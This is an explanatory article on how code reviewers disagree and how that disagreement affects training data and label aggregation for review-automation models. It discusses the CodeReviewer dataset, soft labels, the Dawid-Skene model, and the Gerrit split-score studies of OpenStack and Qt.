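# Learning from reviewer disagreement in code review feedback

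## What code review records and how annotation research treats disagreement

In code review, developers read and comment on a colleague's edits to a program before the edits enter the shared code base. The practice descends from the formal inspections that Michael Fagan set out in 1976, but the modern form is lighter. A few developers read the edits in a web tool such as GitHub or Gerrit, comment on particular lines, and say whether the work is ready. The tool stores these reviews, and over the past decade researchers have used them to train models that predict which edits need work, write review comments, or make the changes that comments request.

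Code reviewers often disagree about the same edits, but a model trained on their records is usually given only one verdict or comment, so it can't learn from the disagreement. Researchers who work with labelled text and images have faced this problem for much longer. To preserve disagreement, they train on the distribution of labels, give each labeller a separate output in the model, predict the votes of a chosen panel, or change the loss function. How much of this carries over to code review depends on what the review records contain, and on whether reviewers disagree because their judgements differ or because one of them is mistaken.

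### One change, from submission to merge

A *change* is a set of edits submitted for review; GitHub users call it a pull request. *Automating Code Review Activities by Large-Scale Pre-training* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2022) reprints a small one. A Java program writes a line to the server's log for each Docker image it sets up, and the change lowers that line from the "info" level, which users see by default, to "finest", which is normally hidden. A reviewer objects that users will no longer understand how their server is configured.

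*A Roadmap for Modern Code Review* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual course of a review: the author submits a change, somebody assigns reviewers, the reviewers comment, the author replies or edits the code, and a reviewer then approves the change, asks for more work, or refers it to a higher authority. Each uploaded version is a *revision*. Reviewers write *review comments* and give a *verdict* on the revision as a whole, which on GitHub means approving or requesting changes and on Gerrit means a score from -2 to +2. After a few rounds, the change merges into the code base or its author abandons it.

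The published example shows one reviewer. Suppose there had been five, and three approved the quieter log while two wanted the message left where users could see it. All five would have understood the code but disagreed about who the log is for.

### Three things to predict

*Previously on... Automating Code Review* (Heumüller and Ortmeier, 2025) surveys 24 systems published between May 2015 and April 2024 and sorts their work into three tasks.

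*Change quality estimation* scores a change from 0, meaning that reviewers would accept it without comment, to 1, meaning that they would comment. The score estimates the chance that reviewers will comment on the change, not the chance that they will reject it. Li and colleagues use a yes-or-no version. Some earlier systems learned from rejections, which are a stricter signal than comments but far rarer. One of them, DACE, had 35,640 pieces of changes from Apache projects to train on, and reviewers had rejected only 769 of them, about 2 per cent.

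*Comment generation* takes a change and returns a review comment. *Code refinement* usually takes the submitted code and a comment, and returns code revised as the comment asks. Generation has since become the field's main focus. Khan, Wang and colleagues (2026) find in *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* that tasks in which the model acts as reviewer account for nearly 60 per cent of datasets from the era of large language models.

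Human reviewers read the earlier comments in a review before deciding whether to add their own. Heumüller and Ortmeier found no quality-estimation system that took earlier conversation as input. A model without that input cannot learn that one reviewer was answering another.

### What the CodeReviewer dataset keeps

Much of this work uses the dataset that Li and colleagues built for their model, CodeReviewer. *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation* (Lin, Thongtanunam and colleagues, 2024) describes the dataset as a widely used benchmark. It draws on 1,161 GitHub projects in nine programming languages, with 7.9 million pull requests in total. Li and colleagues split the changes into diff hunks, which are short runs of changed lines with a few unchanged lines around them, and matched hunks to comments. About 2.5 million hunks had a comment and 4.3 million had none.

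For quality estimation they counted every commented hunk as suspicious and every uncommented one as correct. Under that rule, the hunk with the log message is suspicious whether one of the five reviewers commented or all five did, so a single comment outweighs any number of silent approvals. The comment doesn't have to be an objection, either. Lin and colleagues reprint one whose writer says only that they are a little confused by two variable names. Silence is an equally unreliable sign that code is correct. Heumüller and Ortmeier cite a finding by Fregnan and colleagues that the number of comments on a file correlates with its place in the tool's alphabetical list, probably because attention fades during a long review. Some code may therefore have been counted as correct only because reviewers were tired when they reached it.

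For comment generation, Li and colleagues removed remarks by the change's own author and, where a hunk had several comments, kept only the earliest. If one reviewer objects to the quieter log and another later defends it, the dataset keeps only the objection. For refinement, they removed every case in which several comments contributed to one revision, saying that modelling such interactions was beyond the paper's scope. That was a reasonable limit for a first large dataset, but those cases are also where one would look for reviewers asking an author for conflicting changes.

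Each example in the resulting dataset pairs one diff with one comment and doesn't record who wrote the comment or who disagreed. GitHub publishes the writer and time of each comment, so this information was lost when the dataset was built, and researchers can recover at least some of it. Lin and colleagues collected the commit and pull-request histories of 826 repositories and used them to add six measures of each reviewer's experience in the project to the CodeReviewer data. They note that earlier studies gave every comment equal weight in training.

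Keeping a single comment also distorts the scoring. On the log change, CodeReviewer made the same point as the human reviewer in different words. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap in word sequences with the reference comment, was 7.97. Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, produced an irrelevant comment calling the change a good example of how to use Docker, and scored higher, at 8.83.

### Hard labels, soft labels and cross-entropy

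In annotation research, an *annotator* is anyone whose judgement of an item serves as a training label. Here the annotators are the reviewers, and their five verdicts on the log message can become a training target in two ways. A *hard label* is a single class. Under *majority vote* it is the class with the most votes, so the target is "approve", written as the probabilities (1, 0) for approve and request changes. A *soft label* uses the vote shares, (0.6, 0.4), as the target.

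Training then needs a *loss function*, a measure of how far the model's prediction lies from the target. The usual one for classes is cross-entropy:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(c) log q(c)

Here p(c) is the target probability of class c, q(c) is the model's probability for it, and the sum runs over the classes. With natural logarithms, the losses for two possible predictions for the log message are as follows.

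| Model's probability of "approve" | Loss against the hard label | Loss against the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.23 |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

The loss against the hard label keeps only the term for "approve", which shrinks towards zero as the model grows more certain of approval. Training therefore pushes the model towards near-certainty about a change that reviewers approved three to two, just as it does for a change that all five approved. The loss against the soft label is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the vote shares, and it rises considerably when the model is more confident than that.

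Five votes still give a crude estimate. If one approving reviewer had voted the other way, the soft label would have dropped from 0.6 to 0.4 and the hard label would have flipped.

### Two views of why annotators disagree

The older view treats disagreement as measurement error. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) studied patient records, where many entries contain such errors. They showed how to estimate each observer's error rate even when nobody knows the patient's true response. Their method, in effect, gives more weight to observers who seem reliable. Majority vote instead assumes that all annotators are equally good at the task, as Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning from Disagreement*. Dawid and Skene dropped that assumption but still assumed that each item has one true label.

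That assumption looks right for much of code review. Lin and colleagues quote a comment warning that a line will crash when a value is null. If four other reviewers had missed the crash and approved, majority vote would have produced the wrong label. A soft label of 0.8 for "approve" would have been little better, because it would have treated four oversights as opinions. A method that learned whose warnings tend to be right might have recovered the correct label.

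*Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) takes the opposing view, that disagreement is "not noise but signal". Aroyo and Welty asked crowd workers which medical relation a sentence expressed between two highlighted terms. For a sentence calling antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus, every worker chose "treats". Another sentence said that people had used DDT against the insects that carry typhus when antibiotics were in short supply, and the votes split between "treats" and "prevents". The split showed that the sentence was vague, which a single label would have hidden. They also found that more detailed guidelines removed disagreement but did not improve quality, because the guidelines forced annotators into choices they might not believe in. Even the medical experts in their study agreed with one another on only 30 per cent of sentences.

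Aroyo and Welty go further, holding that truth is entirely relative outside mathematics. That seems too strong for code, where a program either crashes on a null value or does not. But they also allow that disagreement may mean a worker is doing a bad job, and later writers have mostly tried to separate the causes. Uma and colleagues collect figures for OntoNotes, a large body of text in which annotators marked which expressions refer to the same thing. Plain error accounted for 25 per cent of the disagreements, limits of the interface and labelling scheme for 43 per cent, and real ambiguity in the language for 31 per cent. Uma and colleagues also distinguish ambiguity from difficulty. Annotators disagree about whether a tiny, blurred photograph shows a cat or an aeroplane, but it can only show one of them. The null value is difficult in this sense, while the log message is closer to a clash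 of preferences, which they list separately as subjectivity.

The term now in use, *human label variation*, comes from Plank (2022), *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*. It covers differences that arise because an item is ambiguous, annotators sincerely differ, or several answers are acceptable. It excludes slips of attention, which are errors. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" suggests that two views cannot both hold. Plank argues that a single ground truth still makes sense where people largely agree, as on whether "learn" is a verb.

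*The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) examines the assumptions behind each view. Researchers who average labels tend to attribute disagreement to biased or incompetent annotators and to assume that it occurs only in "subjective" tasks. But an annotator whose labels are far from the group's mean is biased only in the statistical sense, and may know something the group does not. Perspectivists, who preserve individual labels, often assume that demographic background explains the differences, but for many tasks it explains little. Most of them also still score their models against the majority vote.

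Fleisig and colleagues cite an experiment in which annotators judged either whether an outfit had certain features or whether it broke a dress code defined by those features. Annotators were less willing to find a violation than to report the features. A code reviewer's verdict resembles the dress-code question. Two reviewers can agree that a function is eighty lines long and still differ on whether that should hold up the change.

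Research has moved a long way towards the newer view, but ordinary practice has moved less. In *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) review more than 110 works on language annotation and describe a shift from predicting a consensus label to predicting the answers of individual annotators, then of groups, and lately the whole distribution of answers. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), whose review covers research from 2020 to 2025 at seven leading venues, argue that the "ground truth" habit still leads people to treat disagreement as technical noise. Xu and Jurgens also warn that the disagreement in a dataset can mix differences of perspective with confusion and fatigue. They cite work by Abercrombie and colleagues in which annotators were inconsistent with themselves about a quarter of the time across four language tasks.

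### Reviewers are not hired annotators

Dawid and Skene worked with patient records, but most of the later evidence for either view comes from people labelling language or images, often for pay. Uma and colleagues describe a typical labelling project as one that either gives each item to two or three experts and then adjudicates, or sends it to a crowd of paid workers. Unlike in code review, the project decides who sees each item, the workers normally label alone, and the item stays the same throughout.

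Reviewers largely choose what they review, or are chosen because they know that part of the code. The five people who review a logging change may be the five who care most about logs, so their votes are a poor sample of what the whole team would say. There are also too few of them. Aroyo and Welty needed about 15 workers per sentence before the pattern of answers settled, and few changes are likely to attract that many reviewers. However, code review does provide long individual histories. Li and colleagues cite a count for the open-source project Qt in which 1,437 reviewers gave more than a million reviews in four years, or roughly 700 each, which is plenty for learning one person's habits.

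Reviewers also read one another's comments. A second reviewer may approve out of deference or because the first reviewer's argument was persuasive, or may not comment because the first has already made the point. Models based on Dawid and Skene's multiply the annotators' probabilities together, which assumes that their votes are independent given the true label. That assumption is doubtful for reviewers, so five matching verdicts may provide much less evidence than five independent ones. The code under review also changes between revisions. When one reviewer requests changes on the first revision and another approves the second, the two may not disagree about anything, since the author has rewritten the code in between.

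Finally, some reviewers can block a change outright. In Gerrit's default configuration, a -2 blocks a change no matter how many colleagues have scored it +1, and only people with the right permission can give one. Whether a change merged therefore depends partly on who had the power to decide, and a researcher who treats merging as the true label sides with the maintainers. Fleisig and colleagues place labelling projects on a range from "democratic" to "expert-driven" and ask researchers to choose their place on it openly. A software project has usually made that choice through its permissions before any researcher collects the data.

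## How often code reviewers disagree, and about what

Gerrit's numeric scores make some disagreements easy to count, such as when one reviewer gives a +1 and another gives a -1 to the same code. In 2020, Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues counted such splits in four large open-source projects for *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores*, then read several hundred of the discussions to find out what the reviewers objected to. Many of the splits turned out not to be disagreements, so the count needs some correction.

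### Split scores in four projects

Two of the projects, Nova and Neutron, belong to OpenStack, a cloud platform built mainly in Python. The other two, QtBase and Qt Creator, belong to Qt, a C++ framework for user interfaces. In all four, only members of the core team can give a +2, which approves a change for merging, or a -2, which blocks it. A +1 or -1 is an opinion that neither approves nor blocks the change. The records start between 2011 and 2013, end in January 2018, and include 49,694 changes with more than one reviewer.

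Hirao and colleagues counted a change as divergent only if the same revision received both a positive and a negative score. They excluded opposing scores on successive revisions because the code had changed in between. When a reviewer changed a score, the researchers kept the first one to capture the initial opinion. This rule misses arguments that continue from one revision to the next and disagreements expressed only in comments, so the researchers treat their rates as a lower bound.

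Among changes with several reviewers, 37 per cent had split scores in Neutron, 32 per cent in Nova, 19 per cent in QtBase and 15 per cent in Qt Creator. Project rules probably account for part of the gap. OpenStack normally requires two +2 scores before a change can merge and Qt requires one, so many Qt changes have only one reviewer (67 per cent in QtBase and 84 per cent in Qt Creator). Among all changes, 30 per cent had split scores in Neutron and 26 per cent in Nova, but only 6 per cent in QtBase and 2 per cent in Qt Creator. A dataset drawn from Qt would therefore show very little conflict, largely because most changes had only one reviewer.

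Most of the splits were mild. Only 466 changes, just under 1 per cent of those with several reviewers, received both a +2 and a -2.

Disagreement sounds more common in an earlier paper on the same two communities, *The Impact of a Low Level of Agreement Among Reviewers* (Hirao, Ihara and colleagues, 2016). It reports that reviewers do not usually reach consensus, and that an individual's final decision usually differs from that of most of the other reviewers. This measure differs from opposing scores on one revision, so the two results can't be compared directly. The paper advises patch authors to choose reviewers who often agree with others' decisions. This might get changes merged faster, but the project would also hear fewer useful objections.

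All these records are nearly nine years old and predate the coding agents that open pull requests today. *VeeReview* (Dautovi and Wu, 2026) cites a dataset of 932,791 pull requests by five such agents. The OpenStack and Qt rates are for human-written changes, and reviewers may disagree more often or less often about agent-written ones.

### Which split changes merged

Each row of the table gives the strongest positive and strongest negative scores on a change, in the order they arrived, and the share of such changes that eventually merged.

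| Scores, in order | Nova | Neutron | QtBase | Qt Creator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2, then -2 | 46% | 58% | 56% | 43% |
| -2, then +2 | 94% | 92% | 82% | 75% |
| +2, then -1 | 83% | 88% | 81% | 81% |
| -1, then +2 | 93% | 96% | 90% | 96% |
| +1, then -2 | 34% | 19% | 28% | 59% |
| -2, then +1 | 50% | 33% | 50% | 56% |
| +1, then -1 | 69% | 71% | 73% | 81% |
| -1, then +1 | 66% | 65% | 70% | 90% |

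The stronger score usually prevailed, but when core reviewers disagreed, the order of their scores made a surprisingly large difference. In Nova, 46 per cent of changes merged when a +2 came before a -2, against 94 per cent when the -2 came first. Counting votes would not distinguish these two groups. Some of the groups are small, however. Nova had 52 changes with the -2 first, and Qt Creator had four, three of which merged. Between a +1 and a -1, order made little difference except in Qt Creator.

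The order probably didn't cause the difference. A core reviewer who gives a +2 after a colleague's -2 has usually had the chance to read the objection, and may consider it temporary or already answered. A -2 that follows an approval is more likely to raise something new. The reasons Hirao and colleagues found in the Nova discussions fit this explanation. When the -2 came first, about 49 changes merged, and in 30 of them the objection concerned timing, often because a release was too close. When the -2 came second, 44 changes were abandoned over their design and 25 because they were unnecessary, compared with one and zero when it came first.

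Positive scores came first in 70 per cent of divergent changes, according to the paper, although its counts for the eight patterns give a figure closer to 80. One likely reason is that once somebody has objected, others who share the concern wait for the next revision without adding a score, a practice open-source developers call lazy consensus. A single -1 may therefore represent several people's opinion.

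Reviewers also differ in how they respond to earlier scores. Hirao and colleagues looked at the five most active reviewers in each project and found that 16 of the 20 interrupted a run of positive scores with a -2 more often than they interrupted a negative run with a +2. The other four never blocked a change that others had scored positively. These four were senior members with managerial roles who seemed to join late to support high-priority work, so their +2 may reflect the project's priorities more than the quality of the code.

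### Mild splits that were not disagreements

Hirao and colleagues read 630 changes from Nova and QtBase that had a +1 and a -1 but no stronger score, to see whether the opposing scores reflected opposing opinions. They found no real disagreement in 407 of them (65 per cent). Typically, the reviewer who gave the -1 had noticed a problem that the reviewer who gave the +1 had missed, and the others then waited for a new revision. These cases resemble the overlooked null value more than the argument over the quieter log message. Among changes with both a +2 and a -2, only about 4 per cent involved no real disagreement.

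False alarms made up 73 per cent of mild splits in Nova and 53 per cent in QtBase. Removing that share of mild splits would cut the overall split rate from 32 to about 20 per cent in Nova and from 19 to about 13 per cent in QtBase. Even these figures may be too high, because the researchers did not read the changes that combined a +2 with a -1, which make up 38 per cent of all splits in the four projects. But the same-revision rule leaves out some real conflicts, which lowers the figures, and the data don't show which error is larger.

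### Timing, duplication and design

To study the strongest conflicts, Hirao and colleagues read every Nova and QtBase change that had both a +2 and a -2. At least two of them labelled each discussion with the concerns behind the negative score, and they talked through any differences in their labels until they agreed. The table counts those labels, and a change can have more than one.

| Concern behind the negative score | Nova, abandoned | Nova, merged | QtBase, abandoned | QtBase, merged |
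|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release schedule or dependence on another change | 30 | 77 | 1 | 1 |
| Design | 45 | 20 | 6 | 10 |
| Unnecessary or already fixed elsewhere | 25 | 7 | 14 | 4 |
| Implementation | 2 | 10 | 2 | 13 |
| Testing | 2 | 13 | 1 | 3 |
| Project policy | 3 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Reviewer persuaded to withdraw the score | – | 10 | – | 16 |

Timing was the largest concern in Nova, with 107 labels across 244 changes, and almost absent from QtBase. The researchers attribute this to different release practices. As an OpenStack release approaches, a senior reviewer may put a "procedural -2" on a change just to keep it out until after the release. In one case, a reviewer approved a change, and another blocked it because it came too late in the schedule, then lifted the block after the release. The two may not have disagreed about the code. Nothing in the diff would have revealed the objection,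 so a model given only the diff could not learn to predict it.

Duplicated work was the other large concern outside the code. Reviewers blocked changes because another change had already fixed the same problem, or because there was no problem to fix. A reviewer who knows about the other fix and one who doesn't can easily give opposite scores, and a link to the earlier change may resolve the disagreement. External concerns, including timing, appeared in 54 per cent of Nova's abandoned strong conflicts and 61 per cent of QtBase's, compared with 32 and 27 per cent of their abandoned mild conflicts.

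Authors also often left the code alone after an objection. Among merged changes with strong conflicts, they did so 61 per cent of the time in Nova and 36 per cent in QtBase, usually because the release date had passed or somebody had persuaded the objector. In one Qt review, the objector suspected that other parts of the code base needed the same fix, and a second reviewer explained why they didn't.

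Design seems to be the most common subject of ordinary technical conflict. It was labeled 65 times in Nova's strong conflicts and 16 times in QtBase's. In both projects, design was also a concern in over half of the abandoned changes where a mild split reflected a real disagreement. In design disputes, reviewers disagree about whether a different solution would have been better, and several solutions may work.

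Rahman, Akter and colleagues (2026) give more recent figures in *Why Do Pull Requests Go Silent?*, but only for pull requests that a bot had marked as inactive. They collected 14,234 of these from 19 GitHub projects and coded samples of the discussions by hand. In 1,500 threads of general comments, they attributed 2.6 per cent of the stalling to a "conflict of perspectives" and 76.6 per cent to failures of coordination, such as missing replies and absent reviewers. In 1,452 threads attached to particular lines of code, they attributed 6.1 per cent to conflicts over design and architecture, and another 18.4 per cent to discussions that never reached a decision.

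The 2.6 per cent figure is a poor guide to how often reviewers disagree with one another. Rahman and colleagues define the category as a conflict between the author and a reviewer, and they include a pull request only after discussion of it has stopped, which leaves out any that people are still arguing about. An author who abandons a pull request because two reviewers want different things might also be recorded only as unresponsive. The researchers cite an earlier survey of 710 open-source developers that lists lack of consensus among the reasons for abandoned pull requests.

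### Agreement beyond chance

Review records show only the opinions that people chose to give. A more direct way to measure agreement is to have several people judge the same items separately and compare their answers. The simplest measure is the share of items on which two people give the same answer, but this can be misleading when one answer is very common. Researchers therefore often report *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

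κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of matching answers. p_e is the share expected by chance if two people each gave every answer as often as they actually did, but without regard to the item. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

Suppose two reviewers each approve 90 of the same 100 changes. By chance, they would both approve 81 per cent and both reject 1 per cent, so p_e is 0.82. If they actually agree on 86 changes, kappa is 0.04 / 0.18, or about 0.22. Their 86 per cent agreement is only slightly better than chance because both reviewers approve nearly everything.

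By a common convention, agreement of 0.61 or higher counts as "substantial". Rahman and colleagues' coders reached 0.74 when sorting stalled pull requests, after they had practised on a shared set of threads and agreed on written definitions. This shows how well people can agree when they classify software discussions with a carefully prepared scheme.

### Judging defects and tests

Software teams might agree more readily about bugs than about taste, and *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this. Two software engineers and a technical director separately labelled 60 review comments that an AI agent had written on real pull requests. Each pull request contained a known bug, and the annotators could see a description of it. They labelled each comment as identifying that bug, making some other valid point, or being noise.

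Any two of the three experts gave the same label between 48 and 75 per cent of the time. Pereira and colleagues did not correct these figures for chance. If the experts had used the three labels equally often, chance agreement would have been 33 per cent and the kappas about 0.22 and 0.63. The real values would differ somewhat, because at least one expert favoured some labels. All three experts and the language model being tested as a judge gave the same label to only 28 per cent of the comments.

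In one labelled comment, the agent warned that some new syntax would fail on versions of Python older than 2.7, if the project still supported them. The published label is "noise", which is reasonable if the project has dropped those versions, but the warning is valid if it hasn't. Two annotators who understand the syntax could still disagree because they know different things about the project.

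The study is small and examines the usefulness of comments. It can't show how often two reviewers would disagree about whether the code has a bug, because the researchers supplied the bug in advance. The OpenStack and Qt records don't show this either. Hirao and colleagues grouped bugs with broken backward compatibility and poor readability under "implementation", so their table has no separate count for bugs.

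Agreement was lower still on whether a change has been properly tested. Dautovi and Wu asked two raters to examine 25 pull requests, 13 of them written by AI agents. The raters labeled each pull request at four levels of work, from the requirement down to the logic of individual modules. Each label recorded whether the pull request contained both the work at that level and a matching check, only one of the two, or neither because the level didn't apply. Each rater assigned 100 labels, and the kappa between the two raters was 0.154.

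This result isn't good evidence of how often code reviewers normally agree, because the raters were applying an unfamiliar scheme, and a low kappa can come from unclear categories as easily as from differing standards. The raters later resolved every disagreement in discussion with the first author. This suggests that many of the differences were about how to apply the labels, though it doesn't prove that there was one right answer each time.

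### Style among people who agree that the code works

A much larger test of style preferences comes from outside code review. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) hired 73 people with software engineering experience and computer science degrees to compare 2,944 pairs of Python programs. Both programs in a pair solved the same problem, but they differed in how many comments they had, how far they divided the work into functions, how readable they were, or how much time and memory they needed. Three people rated each pair from 0 (a strong preference for the first program) to 5 (a strong preference for the second), with no neutral option.

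One pair contained two versions of a Fibonacci function, the first with few comments and the second with a comment on nearly every step. One rater gave the pair a 5 and the other two gave it a 1. Across the dataset, two raters of the same pair differed by 1.74 points on average. They differed most on commenting (1.93 points), followed by modularity (1.81), complexity (1.67) and readability (1.49).

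Mokhova and colleagues left out kappa and similar coefficients because they did not want to imply that each pair had a correct answer. For comparison, two people who each picked one of the six points at random, with equal probability, would differ by 1.94 on average. For commenting, then, one expert's rating seems almost useless for predicting another's. The comparison is only approximate, since people don't use all six points equally often.

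Preferences about complexity varied even though running time and memory use can be measured. The researchers examined 20 pairs where GPT-5 and at least one expert disagreed about complexity, and found that the model and some of the experts had assumed conditions that the problem didn't state. For instance, the model might favour code that was faster on average, while an expert was thinking about the worst case. Some disagreements that look like differences of taste may therefore come from different assumptions about what the code is for.

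Unlike these raters, reviewers on one project know what the software is for and often share a style guide. Mokhova and colleagues separately surveyed 25 engineers, who agreed that project requirements influence all four choices. Conflict over style is therefore probably milder inside a project than in this experiment. It may also seldom affect a verdict, since a reviewer can prefer more code comments and still approve the change. Rahman and colleagues traced 7.7 per cent of stalled line-level discussions to style and formatting, but that figure covers all unfinished requests for such changes, whether or not anyone objected to them. It remains unknown how often style alone leads reviewers to different verdicts.

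### Scope

Reviewers who agree about what the code does can still disagree about how much it should do. In one QtBase review that Hirao and colleagues describe, the first reviewer gave a +2, and another then gave a -2, arguing that the change should cover more before it merged. The two argued for five days without agreeing. The change's author, who had contributed several times before, took no part in the discussion, abandoned the change a month later, and never submitted another to the project. The researchers did not label disagreements about scope separately, so there is no count of similar cases.

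A small study of software specifications suggests why reviewers disagree so much about scope. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification-Code Alignment*, Erata, Zhou and Huan (2026) used a language model to look for places where the written requirements for an old credit-card application did not match its code. Five specialists judged 24 of the reported mismatches. A majority confirmed 15 and rejected seven, and the panel tied on two. Agreement was low overall.

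The specialists unanimously confirmed six of the seven findings about data and business rules, but they were divided over findings about navigation and screen behaviour. The requirements were meant to guide a replacement for the old system, which might keep the rules but redesign the screens. A missing description of a screen is a defect only if the new system has to preserve that screen. Erata and colleagues conclude that reviewers need to know the intended scope before they can judge an omission. Knowing the scope would also help in many code reviews, where a second reviewer's judgment that a change is incomplete may depend on a goal the author never wrote down.

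## Telling reviewer mistakes from real differences of judgement

When one reviewer scores a change positively and another negatively, the scores don't show why they disagreed. The two may have argued for five days about the scope of the change, or one may have noticed a crash that the other missed. One of the scores is wrong only in the second case. Anyone who trains a model on such scores has to separate mistakes from differences of judgement first, or use a method that does so. The evidence for telling them apart can come from voting patterns over many changes, from what reviewers wrote, or from checks outside the review, such as tests.

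### Where a conflict comes from

Suppose a change adds a database query to a web page, and one reviewer approves it while another objects. The approving reviewer may have made a mistake and missed that the query crashes for users without an account. The objector may lack context, not knowing that only a few administrators ever open the page. Both may expect the query to add 40 milliseconds but disagree about whether that is too slow. The objector may prefer to put the query in another module, where it would work equally well. Or the approving reviewer may never have read a project rule against querying the database from a page.

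The scores are the same in all five cases. But disagreements caused by an error, missing context or an unknown rule should end once both reviewers know the same facts, while differences of threshold or preference can persist however much the reviewers explain. One practical test is therefore to show each reviewer the other's reasons and see whether either changes their verdict. Researchers have tried something similar with language data. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (Yung, Ignatev and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal by Weber-Genzel and colleagues to have annotators explain their labels in an extra round, and to use the explanations to separate errors from real variation. Code reviewers already explain many of their objections, but they often approve without giving a reason. A changed verdict also doesn't prove that a reviewer was persuaded, since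 they may have given way to someone more senior.

Yung and colleagues sorted by hand the disagreements between annotators who had judged how one sentence relates to the next, for instance as its cause or as a contrast to it. They examined all 300 labels that the same three people had given to 100 sentence pairs. Of these labels, 35 per cent matched at least one of the other two for the same pair. The researchers attributed another 31 per cent to ambiguity in the text, 15 per cent to subtle cues or complicated sentences, 11 per cent to error and 8 per cent to the design of the task. Errors therefore made up about a sixth of the disagreements, and ambiguity nearly half.

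These proportions come from language annotation and probably don't carry over to code review, where oversights seem to cause most of the mild score splits. The categories are also imprecise. "Ambiguity" includes both individual preference and disagreements that more of the surrounding text might have resolved. A label counted as an error when the researchers could find no justification for it. They also noticed that two annotators in the larger dataset tended to choose "no relation" when a passage was hard to interpret. Those labels look like opinions in the data but were closer to giving up, and a tired reviewer's +1 may sometimes be the same.

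### Estimating each reviewer's error rates

Reading every discussion is slow, and many verdicts have no discussion. Dawid and Skene's 1979 model uses only the verdicts. It assumes that every item has one true label, that each annotator has fixed error rates, and that annotators err independently. If the question is whether a change is defective, each reviewer has one rate for how often they object to defective changes and another for how often they object to sound ones.

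Suppose that 30 per cent of changes are defective. Reviewer A objects to 80 per cent of the defective changes and 10 per cent of the sound ones. Reviewer B is less discerning, and objects to 50 and 30 per cent. When only A objects, Bayes' rule gives the chance of a defect:

P(defect | only A objects) = (0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.120 / 0.169 ≈ 0.71

The three numbers in the top line are the share of changes that are defective, A's chance of objecting to a defective change, and B's chance of letting one pass. The second product in the bottom line is the same calculation for sound changes. The table gives the results for all four voting patterns, with the counts expected in 1,000 changes.

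| Verdicts | Changes | Defective changes among them | Chance of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both object | 141 | 120 | 85% |
| Only A objects | 169 | 120 | 71% |
| Only B objects | 219 | 30 | 14% |
| Neither objects | 471 | 30 | 6% |

In both middle rows, a majority vote would be tied and a soft label would be 0.5. But a defect is likely when only A objects, and when only B objects it is less likely than it was before review, because A's approval is stronger evidence than B's objection.

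Nobody knows the rates in advance, so Dawid and Skene estimated them with expectation-maximisation, which they called "slow but sure". The algorithm alternates between two steps, described in the documentation for *DawidSkene*, software from the data-labelling company Toloka. The first step uses the current error rates to compute the probability of each true label, as in the table. The second uses those probabilities to recompute the error rates. For example, A objected to the changes in the top two rows, which contain 240 of the 300 defective changes, so A's detection rate comes out at 80 per cent again. The algorithm has then converged. If the starting guess is worse, it repeats the two steps until the rates stop changing.

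### Too few shared reviews

The verdicts of two reviewers cannot determine the rates in this example. The four counts in the table supply only three independent numbers, since they must add up to 1,000, and the model has five unknowns. The same counts would also arise if half of all changes were defective, A objected to 41 per cent of the defective changes and 21 per cent of the sound ones, and B objected to about 65 per cent of the defective changes and 7 per cent of the sound ones. B would now be the more reliable reviewer. The chance of a defect when only A objects would fall from 71 to 42 per cent, and the chance when only B objects would rise from 14 to 88 per cent. Collecting more verdicts from the same two reviewers would not show which set of rates is right.

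Adding a third reviewer usually makes it possible to estimate the reviewers' error rates. Three reviewers can produce eight voting patterns, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers, enough to estimate the model's seven unknowns. All three reviewers have to judge the same changes, and their errors have to be independent. The researcher must also assume that reviewers do better than guessing, because otherwise the model would fit the verdicts just as well with the labels "defective" and "sound" swapped.

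Few projects have much data of this kind. Most of the Qt changes had only one reviewer. Suppose that A and two colleagues have reviewed 20 changes together, and six were defective. Even if somebody knew which six, A's detection rate would be hard to measure. If the true rate were 80 per cent, A would catch four of the six about a quarter of the time and all six about as often, so the estimate could easily be 67 or 100 per cent. Splitting the reviews by area of the code, to allow for somebody who knows the network layer but not the user interface, would leave even fewer for each estimate. Lin and colleagues avoid the need for shared reviews by using each reviewer's experience as the sign of quality, but experience is only indirect evidence of who was right.

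Lazy consensus also makes oversights harder to identify, because reviewers who agree with an objection may not vote. If a researcher treats their missing votes as approvals, the model will include oversights that never happened. Leaving the missing votes out is safer, but it ignores support the objection probably had.

### When there is no single right answer

With enough shared reviews, the model works well for questions like whether code crashes on a null value, but poorly when reviewers want different things. Suppose most of a team likes quiet logs, but one operations engineer, who has to diagnose failures at night, objects to every change that hides a useful message. The engineer catches 80 per cent of defects and objects to only 10 per cent of the other changes that the majority considers sound. If a fifth of the changes that the majority considers sound hide useful messages, the engineer's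 apparent false-alarm rate rises from 10 to 28 per cent.

The error also affects how the model treats the engineer's other comments. If 30 per cent of changes are defective, an objection from this engineer, taken alone, should imply a 77 per cent chance of a defect. The inflated false-alarm rate lowers that to 55 per cent. The model gives less weight to the engineer's warnings about crashes because it treats a consistent view about logs as carelessness.

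Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, tested this weakness on synthetic labels. They simulated 150 annotators, 80 per cent in a majority group and 20 per cent in a minority, and gave each of 500 items five labels. The two groups held different true opinions on some items, and annotators sometimes answered at random. Majority vote, the Dawid-Skene model and three related models all recovered the majority's opinion well, but they recovered less of the minority's as the share of items that divided the groups grew.

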